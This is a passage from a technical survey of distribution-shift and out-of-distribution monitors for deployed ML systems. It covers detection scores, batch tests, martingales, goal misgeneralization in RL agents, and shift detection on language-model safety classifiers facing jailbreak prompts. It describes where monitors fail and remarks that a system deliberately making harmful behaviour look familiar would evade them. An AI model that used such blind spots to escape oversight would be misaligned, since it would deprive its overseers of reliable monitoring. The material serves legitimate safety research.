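Larger networks and broader training data helped more, but only gradually. For the largest DINOv2 transformer, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%, and the best practical score did much worse than the oracle. In a comparison of 54 networks, MSP's AUROC generally rose with accuracy on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-OOD it varied more among networks with accuracy above about 75%. Some of the best networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, so their results partly reflect earlier exposure to the supposedly new classes.

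**Outlier exposure** trains the classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of outliers. It minimises

L = L_ID + α L_out

where L_ID is the ordinary classification loss and α sets the weight of the second term. L_out is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on an outlier and equal probabilities for all K classes. Its lowest possible value is log K, which the classifier reaches when it gives every class the same probability.

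Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10, with a separate collection of photographs as the outliers. Detection improved for most collections of new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Compared with ordinary training, the classifier's accuracy fell on CIFAR-10, and it fell by more than 10% on images of the known classes that were corrupted or came from other sources. In a system that will encounter both new classes and poor weather, this training could cause more errors than it helps catch.

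Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found a similar cost in several other methods that train classifiers for OOD detection. Some lost about 15% of their accuracy under slight noise. They explain this with a lower bound on the classification loss under covariate shift:

loss ≥ C − √(2(L_out − log K)) − 2d

In this bound, L_out is measured on inputs from new classes, C is a constant for the given models and distributions, and d measures how differently the available models can behave on new classes and on altered images of known ones. As the classifier becomes more uncertain about new classes, L_out approaches log K and the bound rises. For example, if the network represents a blurred cat and an unknown animal similarly, training it to be uncertain about the animal makes it uncertain about the cat too.

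When d is large, the bound is weak and the trade-off may be avoidable. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that separates the uncertainty caused by new classes from other uncertainty, and report state-of-the-art detection without losing accuracy under covariate shift. Like outlier exposure, their method still requires choosing outliers for training.

Another remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for unknown inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to that class, but could not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. An extra class therefore works mainly as a targeted monitor for inputs that resemble the examples used to train it.

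### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

Better features cannot reveal a pure concept shift, because the inputs contain no sign of it. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a monitor for models that classify rows of a table. Unlike the scores above, the monitor tests a whole batch of unlabelled inputs. It briefly retrains the model's final layers to contradict its original predictions on the batch while still classifying a set of familiar labelled examples correctly. If the model can easily do both, the batch probably differs from the training data.

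They simulated concept shift by systematically swapping the correct labels and leaving the inputs unchanged. In a separate test, they changed how common each class was. The table shows the AUROC and the accuracy lost after the labels changed for four of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | No shift | New class proportions | New labels | Accuracy lost with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
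| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |

On nine of the ten datasets, changing the labels moved the AUROC by no more than 0.03, even though accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. Covertype was the exception because the sampling procedure also changed its inputs slightly. The monitor detected new class proportions on most datasets but missed them on Bank Marketing, where the classes have such similar inputs that changing their proportions barely changes the overall input distribution.

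The result for new labels follows from the design, since the inputs stayed the same. It illustrates the argument but does not show how often real concept shifts leave the inputs unchanged. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a benchmark study in which detectors without labels detected a concept shift only when the inputs shifted too. A real concept shift might well change the inputs, but the monitor would then be detecting the input change, whose size may have little to do with the harm.

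Even a list of recent correct outputs may not reveal a shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example with two independent inputs, X₁ and X₂, each normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. Apart from random noise, the correct output changes from X₁²X₂ to X₁X₂². For the input (2, 1), it changes from 4 to 2. But the overall distribution of outputs stays the same, because the shift only swaps the roles of two inputs that have the same distribution. To notice the shift, a developer has to compare outputs for particular inputs.

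*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) notes that the limit on monitoring without labels doesn't apply when other information about the change is available. A hospital could require staff to report every change in diagnostic criteria to whoever maintains the classifier. It could also have radiologists check a random sample of films. If the classifier normally misreads 10% of films and a new definition raises this to 20%, a sample of 100 would contain about 20 errors instead of the usual 10, a difference of more than three standard deviations.

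### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system acts competently on OOD inputs but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so heading for the end earned the same reward as heading for the coin. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided enemies and obstacles, so their behaviour showed few signs of failure until they missed the coin.

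In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could recognise the changed levels and ask for help. When it asked, a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, chose the action. The researchers ran 1,000 levels and compared methods for deciding when to ask, all of which asked equally often.

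Five scores based on the agent's outputs all did better than never asking for help. But the agent usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and flags those that land far away. It clearly beat the output scores when applied to the agent's internal features, but only slightly when applied to the raw images, perhaps because the coin occupies so few pixels.

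Asking for help at random times did significantly better than the output scores and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought in the second agent early in the level, before the first agent had made a mistake. So an improvement over never asking doesn't show that a monitor recognised the danger, because some of the improvement can come from asking often enough.

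To find out what a better method could achieve, they trained two policies for requesting help on the changed levels themselves, which a real developer could not do. Both performed far better than the other methods. The policy given raw images asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The policy given the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay.

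Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because ledges might have been an easier cue to learn, but their explanation resembles the one for the dogs. During training, the coin's position gave the agent no information beyond what the wall provided, so learning to recognise the coin would have helped it little.

The deployment inputs may all be familiar. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes shifts in which situations that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute are very rare in training but common in deployment. As in the earlier example of driving at dusk, only the frequency of familiar inputs may change, so a monitor that tests one input at a time might accept them all.

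More varied training can prevent the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins throughout the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. However, a developer would have to suspect before training that the coin's position matters. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting an agent's behaviour from its training. It uses more than 100 training pipelines and tests each in over 250 OOD environments.

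*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared methods for requesting help in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method had the best result in more than three of them, and random requests again did surprisingly well. Output scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. Among policies trained directly on the test conditions, those given raw observations did better in 15 environments than those given only the agent's features or outputs. Many of these environments, such as larger mazes, test a lack of skill more than a wrong goal, so the results mainly support the finding that an agent's features can omit useful information.

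Robots that follow written instructions can fail in a similar way. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) examines a model that converts camera images and an instruction into movements. When the robot competently carried out a forbidden action, an alarm based on the entropy of the model's outputs went off in only 21% of attempts. Monitors that read the goal from the model's activations flagged all 95 of these attempts, but also all 25 in which the robot stalled. They did no better than a rule that checks the instruction for the word "not".

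All of these failures are accidental. An attacker or a system that deliberately makes harmful behaviour look familiar would be even harder to detect.

### How much the scores can still catch

Supporters of heuristic monitors can accept all of these failures and still argue that partial detection is useful. If one input in a thousand is OOD and leads to a failure, even a monitor with an FPR@95 of 60% meets the cost condition given earlier, as long as a silent failure costs more than about 126 times as much as an alarm. That ratio is plausible for a missed hazard on a road.

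Li and colleagues instead recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. These may also be unavailable, because a developer who doesn't know which kinds of shift to expect can only guess at that probability.

The reply is also right that much of the critique concerns detectors trained on narrow class labels. A network trained on varied images is more likely to learn the difference between cats and dogs, or between chests and knees. Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining generally improves detection, as it did in Keser and colleagues' driving tests.

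Broad pretraining helps less with new classes inside a specialised field. According to *Domain Feature Collapse*, pretrained models used without further training struggle with such classes because they lack features specific to the field. A general vision model might recognise that a knee X-ray does not belong among chest X-rays, yet miss a lung disease that was absent from training. Overall recall can hide this weakness. If a monitor catches 40% of OOD inputs but nearly all of those it catches are knee X-rays, it offers little protection against unfamiliar lung diseases.

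The reply does not apply to pure concept shift, where a monitor flags the affected inputs no more often than before the shift. It applies only partly to goal misgeneralization. An image-based monitor could in principle detect a misplaced coin, but an ordinary score gives no special weight to the few pixels that matter.

The scores are most useful when an input differs visibly from the training data and the features capture that difference. In the OpenOOD results, for example, AUROCs were higher for images far from the training data than for images similar to it. Batch tests can also detect changes in the proportions of familiar classes if those classes look different enough from one another. Nguyen and colleagues' monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.92 for such changes on seven of their ten datasets.

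Distance can also help detect failures in language models that use tools, if those failures differ from normal operation. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares a model's activations with those from earlier successful runs in simulated airline and retail customer service. The distance was a usable signal for detecting runs that missed their goal without producing an error message. Finding the step where a run went wrong is a weaker test of the monitor, because the labelled errors tended to come near the end, so a simple rule based on position could do well.

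At the hospital, a heuristic monitor would be a reasonable safeguard against knee films, corrupted files and images from a faulty scanner. Its features should come from a network trained on more than chest X-rays, and radiologists would still need to check some of the films the monitor doesn't flag.

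## When a covariate shift monitor does better

A heuristic monitor evaluates each input separately, so it can miss a small change that appears in every input. A covariate shift monitor compares a group of recent inputs with reference data from training. It is a targeted monitor because it tests for changes in P(X) and relies on P(Y | X) staying the same.

### One film or a batch of 200

Suppose a monitor records one number for each chest film, such as its brightness, and that on familiar films this number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of familiar films. A new scanner then raises every value by 0.3. Films that would have measured above 2.03 now cross the threshold, so the monitor flags 2.1% of films. In 200 films, it raises about four alarms instead of two.

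The mean of a batch varies much less than a single value. For 200 independent films, its standard deviation is 1/√200 = 0.071, so the shift puts the batch mean

z = 0.3 / 0.071 = 4.2

standard deviations away from its usual value. A test with a false alarm rate of 1% per batch would detect this shift about 97% of the time.

If the old scanner stays in use but one film in the batch lies 8 standard deviations from the mean, perhaps because it shows a knee, the single-input monitor flags it easily. The batch test will usually miss it, because the film moves the batch mean by only 8/200 = 0.04, or 0.57 of that mean's standard deviation. A larger batch makes the film even harder to detect, because it moves the mean of 2,000 films by only 0.004.

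In general, if a share δ of the inputs moves by d standard deviations, the mean of n inputs moves on average by

z = δ d √n

The batch test's result depends on the product of δ and d, while the single-input monitor's recall depends only on d. If a fifth of the films shifted by 1.5, z would again be 4.2, and the single-input monitor would catch about 20% of the affected films.

A batch can also reveal a shift that raises no alarms. In an earlier example, every deployment input was one that the monitor accepts. If the monitor normally flags 5% of inputs, a batch of 200 from the training distribution should produce about ten alarms, and would produce none only about once in 28,500 times. A batch with no alarms is therefore strong evidence of a shift.

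### Comparing a window with the reference data

Real inputs have many features, and a shift may change their spread or their combinations rather than a mean. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests when there was no established practice for images.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on one number per input. For every value, it compares the share of old inputs at or below that value with the share of new ones, then takes the largest gap. With a large reference set and 200 new films, an alarm threshold of about 0.115 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. The scanner's shift of 0.3 produces a true gap of 0.119, so the KS test would detect it in more than half of all batches. That is less often than the test of the mean, but the KS test can also detect changes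 in spread and shape. A single film can change the gap by at most 1/200, however extreme its value.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works on many features at once. It uses a kernel k, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), two old inputs at 0 and 1 have a similarity of 0.607, as do two new inputs at 3 and 4. The average similarity between old and new inputs is 0.04, so the estimate of MMD² is 1.13. If the new inputs were at 0.5 and 1.5, that average would be 0.743 and the estimate would be −0.27, which gives no sign of a shift. To find a p-value, the developer repeatedly shuffles the labels "old" and "new" and counts how often the shuffled data give an MMD at least as large as the original data did.

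With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Given enough inputs, the test can therefore detect any change in P(X), including the earlier example in which every point moves to a diagonal line without changing its density score. No single-input score has that property. However, the test may need a very large number of inputs. Rabanser and colleagues warn that kernel tests lose power as the number of features grows and scale badly with the size of the dataset.

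A classifier can serve as a third kind of test:

1. Split both the old and the new inputs into halves.
2. Train a classifier on the first halves to tell old from new.
3. Measure its accuracy on the second halves, which should be close to 50% if nothing has changed.

With 100 old and 100 new films held out, a classifier that labels 120 of them correctly would give a p-value of about 0.3%. The classifier's flexibility reduces the test's power. For the scanner that raises brightness by 0.3, even the best possible classifier would label only 56% of films correctly, or about 112 of the 200. That gives a z of 1.7, compared with 4.2 for the test of the mean.

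All of these tests assume that the inputs within each set are independent draws. If they are, the developer can set the false alarm rate per window, but none of the tests guarantees a particular recall for a window of fixed size.

Rabanser and colleagues tried the tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with samples of 10 to 10,000 images and simulated shifts such as added noise and a partly missing class. Because the images had so many features, they also tried several ways of condensing them first. Applying two-sample tests to the outputs of a classifier already trained on the task worked best overall. Reducing the images to these outputs must hide some shifts, but they speculated that such shifts are very rare when nobody is trying to defeat the monitor. The chest X-ray results described earlier are evidence against that, since comparing outputs caught fewer than 5% of changes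 in the proportion of women.

The classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can also rank the new inputs by how confidently it identifies them as new. A person can label the top-ranked inputs and check whether the deployed model gets them right. If it does, the shift is probably benign. This takes far fewer labels than a random sample would need to cover the same unusual inputs, but the resulting error rate applies only to the top-ranked inputs.

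### Estimating errors by reweighting

The assumption that P(Y | X) stays the same lets a developer estimate the new error rate without any new labels. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the inputs before and after the shift, and let w(x) = q(x)/p(x) be the density ratio. Then

error rate after the shift = average, over the old data, of w(X) × error(X, Y)

where error(X, Y) is 1 if the classifier gets the input wrong and 0 otherwise. The formula works because multiplying p(x) by w(x) gives q(x), while the chance of a mistake on any given x is the same before and after.

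For example, suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled films, 10% of them from a portable scanner. The classifier misreads 20% of the portable films and 5% of the others, so its overall error rate is 6.5%. At a new hospital, half the films come from portable scanners. Each portable film in the old data therefore gets a weight of 5, and each other film gets a weight of 5/9. With these weights, the estimated error rate at the new hospital is 12.5%.

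The estimate is less precise than 1,000 films would normally give. A common measure of this precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 360 here. As in the earlier example of night scenes, the old data must contain some portable films.

The more serious risk is that P(Y | X) changes too. Suppose the new hospital also applies a stricter definition of pneumonia, and the true error rate is 25%. The estimate remains 12.5%, because every label in the calculation follows the old definition.

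The developer must also estimate w(x), usually again with a classifier that tells old inputs from new. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability c(x) of being new, then w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)), so a probability of 0.75 means a weight of 3.

The method fails if the classifier separates the two sets perfectly. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applied it to four classifiers that screen language model prompts for harmful content. After detecting a shift, the system reweighted its calibration data to restore coverage, the share of prompts for which its set of plausible labels includes the correct one. For three of the four, the old and new feature vectors were so easy to separate that every calibration example received the minimum weight. Equal weights are equivalent to no reweighting,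 but they gave an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which looks ideal.

Compressing the features to 32 dimensions raised coverage on a set of jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the 90% target. These figures do not isolate covariate shift, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the later ones all harmful. In a control test on another of the classifiers, Leong split familiar data at random. The method told the two parts apart with 94% accuracy on its own training examples, but did no better than chance on held-out ones. A developer should therefore test the method on held-out data before trusting its weights.

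### Testing continuously with martingales

Martingale tests are designed for continuous use, where the false alarms of repeated tests would otherwise add up. They treat monitoring as a series of fair bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. For each new input, compute a conformal p-value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed.
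3. Multiply the stake by a function of the p-value whose average between 0 and 1 is 1.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches a limit c.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the stake by 1 + ε(p − 0.5) after each input, where p is the input's p-value and ε can be −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If a shift kept the p-values near 0.1, a stake of 1 would grow past 100 after 14 inputs. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can expect to increase the stake, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. A monitor that raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

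The guarantee requires exchangeable inputs. It also requires each p-value to be independent of the earlier ones, or at least bets on each p-value to be fair given the earlier ones. Leong compared every new score with the same fixed reference set, which does not ensure this second condition. Leong therefore presents the false alarm rates of at most 1% as measurements, not guaranteed limits.

A developer who wants faster detection can accept a weaker guarantee. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the gains from bets started at different times and ensures an average wait of at least c inputs before a false alarm. Prinster and colleagues used an average of 20,000 inputs, which at 200 films a day would mean one false alarm every 100 days on average.

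### Telling a worn sensor from a new airport

An alarm is more useful if it indicates what to repair. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. They ran one martingale on the images and another on the aircraft's estimated position and heading relative to the centreline. They expected a degraded camera to change the images first, and a new airport to change the aircraft's path as well.

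Each monitor used a neural network trained to tell which of two samples was more recent. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess. The monitor started with a stake of 1, which each correct answer multiplied by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. The alarm went off when the stake reached 100, which took at least 13 correct answers. On average, the alarm for a degraded camera came after 14.9 samples, compared with 38.1 for an earlier martingale method. For a new airport, the averages were 21.7 and 62.8. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials without a shift.

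Both monitors eventually respond to either cause, so the diagnosis depends on which one responds first. In a later experiment, the right monitor responded first every time. The image monitor took 15.5 samples to detect a degraded camera, and the other monitor took 26.2. At a new airport, the image monitor took 22.7 samples and the other took 16.4.

Hindy and colleagues then measured how much the diagnosis helped. The table shows the mean squared error of the position and heading estimates, which was 0.17 before the shift. The right response was to replace the camera if it had degraded, and to retrain the model with more weight on recent images if the airport was new.

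| Change | No response | Ordinary retraining | Response for the other cause | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

They also compared the monitors with scheduled maintenance, in which the aircraft received every repair at fixed intervals. When maintenance was twice as frequent as the shifts, the aircraft on scheduled maintenance had a lower average error (0.248 against 0.281) but still crashed an average of 3.8 times, while the monitored aircraft had no crashes. A shift soon after maintenance could cause a crash within 45 steps, long before the next repair.

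These conditions are favourable because the designers knew both causes and chose a monitor for each. A cause they had not considered could also set off one of the monitors, which would then suggest the wrong repair.

### Alarms only when performance is likely to fall

With enough data, a two-sample test will detect even trivial changes, many of them harmless. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M that should respond only to changes that reduce accuracy. It relies on disagreement between models that fit the training data about equally well. If these models give different answers on new inputs, the training data did not determine what the answers should be.

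D3M works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier with a probabilistic last layer, from which the developer can draw many alternative sets of predictions.
2. Take a batch of familiar inputs, find the set of predictions that differs most from the classifier's own, and record the share of inputs on which they differ. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Compute the same figure for each batch in deployment, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded figures.

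Once running, the monitor needs neither labels nor the training data, which makes it easier to use with confidential records. An older method, Detectron, needs the training data to remain available because it trains new models to disagree with the deployed model on each batch.

The table shows the share of harmful shifts that each method detected in batches of 10 or 50 inputs, at a target false alarm rate of 10%. The shifted data were heart disease records from different hospitals, new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, and tissue images from different hospitals.

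| Monitor | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | Photographs, 10 | Photographs, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on classifier outputs | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Classifier telling old from new | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
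| Detectron | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The photographs look so much like the originals that the general tests detected almost none of the shifts with 50 images, while the two methods based on disagreement detected most of them. D3M's recall with 50 inputs was unstable on the heart records, with a standard deviation of 0.33 across ten runs.

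Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested the methods on a harmless shift in hospital data, using a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and tested it on later half-year periods, in which its performance barely fell. D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they instead trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, its performance dropped clearly and all the methods detected the change.

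The theory behind D3M is weaker than these results. It assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same, and its guarantees concern disagreement, not accuracy. Models can disagree about new inputs that the deployed classifier gets right. The paper gives a condition under which disagreement does imply lower accuracy, but no real shift can meet it. The disagreement rate would have to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, including disagreement, so the disagreement rate cannot rise by more than the distance itself. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts therefore comes from the experiments.

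### When the correct outputs change too

Prinster and colleagues address both kinds of change, but their main monitor needs labels. Their example is a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. A shift towards younger patients could be harmless if the training data include many of them and their risk is easy to predict, but a shift towards much older patients could be harmful because the training data include few of them. A new microbe that causes especially severe illness in children would change the correct prediction for a given age.

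WATCH runs two martingales. The main one measures how far each prediction is from the correct output, once that output is known, and the secondary one uses only the inputs. When the secondary martingale detects a change in the inputs, WATCH estimates density ratios and uses them to reweight the main martingale's data. The main martingale should then raise an alarm only if the reweighting is inadequate or P(Y | X) has changed.

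| Inputs only | Main martingale, with labels | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change detected | No alarm | Covariate shift that reweighting can handle |
| Change detected | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| No change detected | Alarm | Concept shift |

If older patients and a new microbe appeared at the same time, both martingales would rise and WATCH would label this an extreme covariate shift. Its diagnosis is therefore unreliable for mixed shifts, which are common in practice.

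In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of inputs after the 500th of 3,000 records. The model's prediction intervals still covered at least 90% of the correct values, so no alarm was necessary. An ordinary martingale raised one, but WATCH did not. When they simulated concept shift in three datasets, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 records to detect it, while an earlier method that tracked the errors directly took 537 to 803. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so the advantage of reweighting is fewer unnecessary alarms. The latest version of the paper corrects a theorem by adding a missing assumption about how new data may depend on past data. That assumption holds for the covariate shifts in the experiments.

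When labels are expensive, a developer can combine a few human labels with many labels from another model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a small question-answering language model that received harder questions after a set time. With the extra labels, the alarm went off significantly sooner on average, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates of the risk.

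### Monitoring the safety classifiers of language models

Leong also tested shift detection on the four safety classifiers. The monitor applied a KS test to the latest 100 or 200 scores. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore.

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 streams, but in 13% of them the alarm came before the change or the monitor also raised one on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100, it detected the change after 40 prompts on average. The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. For Singlish, it was 32 prompts with a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and 94 with Llama Guard. In a smaller test, MMD on the classifiers' internal features detected every shift as soon as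 it had a full window of 100 new prompts.

These results are less impressive than they look, because most of the new prompts were harmful and the old ones were not. A good safety classifier should score harmful prompts higher, so the alarm may only show that more of them are arriving. Leong states that the test does not measure loss of accuracy.

A wider mix of harmless prompts, including code and creative writing, also raised the DeBERTa classifier's false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%. A reference set for a general assistant therefore needs to reflect its actual users rather than the classifier's training data.

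A small share of unusual prompts was hard to detect, as the formula for z suggests. In a simulation with the DeBERTa classifier, the KS test with a window of 100 detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of the prompts came from the new source. CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4%, but it needed about 930 prompts to do so. It may also be unreliable in practice, because it raised false alarms on almost every stream in one run on the wider mix of harmless prompts, while in another its false alarm rate stayed below 7%, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

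### Conditions for replacing or joining the heuristic monitor

A covariate shift monitor can replace the heuristic one when the expected changes affect many inputs at once, no single error is catastrophic, and the response is to repair or retrain the system instead of withholding one output. The developer can estimate how many extra errors will occur while the window fills by multiplying the window size by the rise in the error rate. In the example with portable scanners, the rise from 6.5% to 12.5% would add about 12 misreadings in a window of 200 films. A hospital that takes 200 films a day would notice after one day, while a clinic that takes ten a day would need almost three weeks.

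If a single unfamiliar input can cause serious harm, the batch monitor should run beside the heuristic one. In a car, the heuristic monitor can respond to an object on the road, while the batch monitor can detect that a camera lens is slowly getting dirty. Adding the batch monitor takes little computation, because the developer can save the heuristic scores and apply a KS test to them. But both monitors then miss any change that leaves the scores the same. A test on separate information, such as the scanner model and the patient's age and sex in medical imaging, also takes little computation and can reveal some of these changes.

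The choice of batch test should depend on how often harmless changes occur. If the mix of inputs is stable, a simple two-sample test is adequate, though a martingale is better if the monitor will run for years. If the mix changes every week, a test for any difference would raise too many alarms, so a monitor based on disagreement is better, or reweighting if the old and new data overlap.

None of the monitors that work without labels is enough if P(Y | X) may change. The developer then needs to regularly collect the correct labels for a sample of inputs, and can use a martingale like the one in WATCH to detect a rise in errors as the labels arrive.

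## When an epistemic uncertainty monitor does better

D3M, the batch monitor described earlier, checks for disagreement between models that fit the training data about equally well. An epistemic uncertainty monitor measures this disagreement for each input separately, so it can show whether the training data determine the prediction for that input. A dissimilarity score does not measure this. Many researchers also use such monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, with mixed results.

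### Estimating the disagreement

In Bayesian terms, training data narrow down the network's weights but don't determine them uniquely. The result is a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data and the prior assumptions well. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it by sampling.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and developers normally disable it afterwards. If they leave it on, repeated passes over the same input give different predictions, which serve as the samples.

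A Bayesian last layer takes even less compute because it treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. The Laplace approximation finds the best-fitting weights and centers a Gaussian distribution on them. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would fit the data much worse. The developer runs the network once per input and samples many last layers.

When a classifier's weights are secret, *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) proposes training a separate ensemble of decision trees to predict its mistakes. This requires the classifier's training data and predictions. Disagreement among the trees stands in for the classifier's epistemic uncertainty.

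The usual measure of disagreement is based on entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two classes and 0 for a certain prediction. If N sampled models give the predictions p₁ to p_N, with average p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/N) [H(p₁) + … + H(p_N)] + I

The left-hand side is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the individual models, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the model's parameters reduces uncertainty about the label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated dropout passes.

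Three cases with two models and two classes show what the formula measures.

| First model | Second model | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first case, each model assigns a fairly high probability to a different answer. In the second, both models assign each label a probability of 0.5. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so MSP computed from it is the same, but mutual information is higher in the first case. In the third case, mutual information is zero whether the input is an ordinary chest film or a knee film that both models confidently classify as healthy lungs.

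### Where more data would help

Suppose a classifier estimates how often pneumonia accompanies each of two patterns on a film. Before training, it treats every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The common pattern appears on 100 training films, 50 of them with pneumonia, and the rare one appears on two, one of them with pneumonia. For both patterns, the predicted probability of pneumonia is 50% and the predictive entropy is 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0.007 bits for the common pattern and 0.16 bits for the rare one. More films could change the prediction for the rare pattern a great deal but would barely change the one for the common pattern.

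A dissimilarity score could flag the rare pattern, but it would also flag other rare inputs for which the training data do determine the correct reading. Films from a new scanner, for example, are unfamiliar, but every network that fits the training data might output the same reading for them. The epistemic monitor then wouldn't flag them, and if the shared reading is correct, it avoids a false alarm.

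Mutual information can also help a developer choose which inputs in a monitor's log to send to a radiologist for labelling first. It equals the information that one new label is expected to give about the model's parameters. In the example, labelling a film with the rare pattern would be about 22 times as informative as labelling one with the common pattern. *OFAL* (2025), a method for selecting training examples, notes that entropy alone does not make this distinction.

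The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different responses. Lahoti and colleagues recommend abstaining when aleatoric uncertainty is high and collecting more data when epistemic uncertainty is high. In their example, a network misclassified an item of clothing with 0.94 confidence, although the training data contained hardly anything like it.

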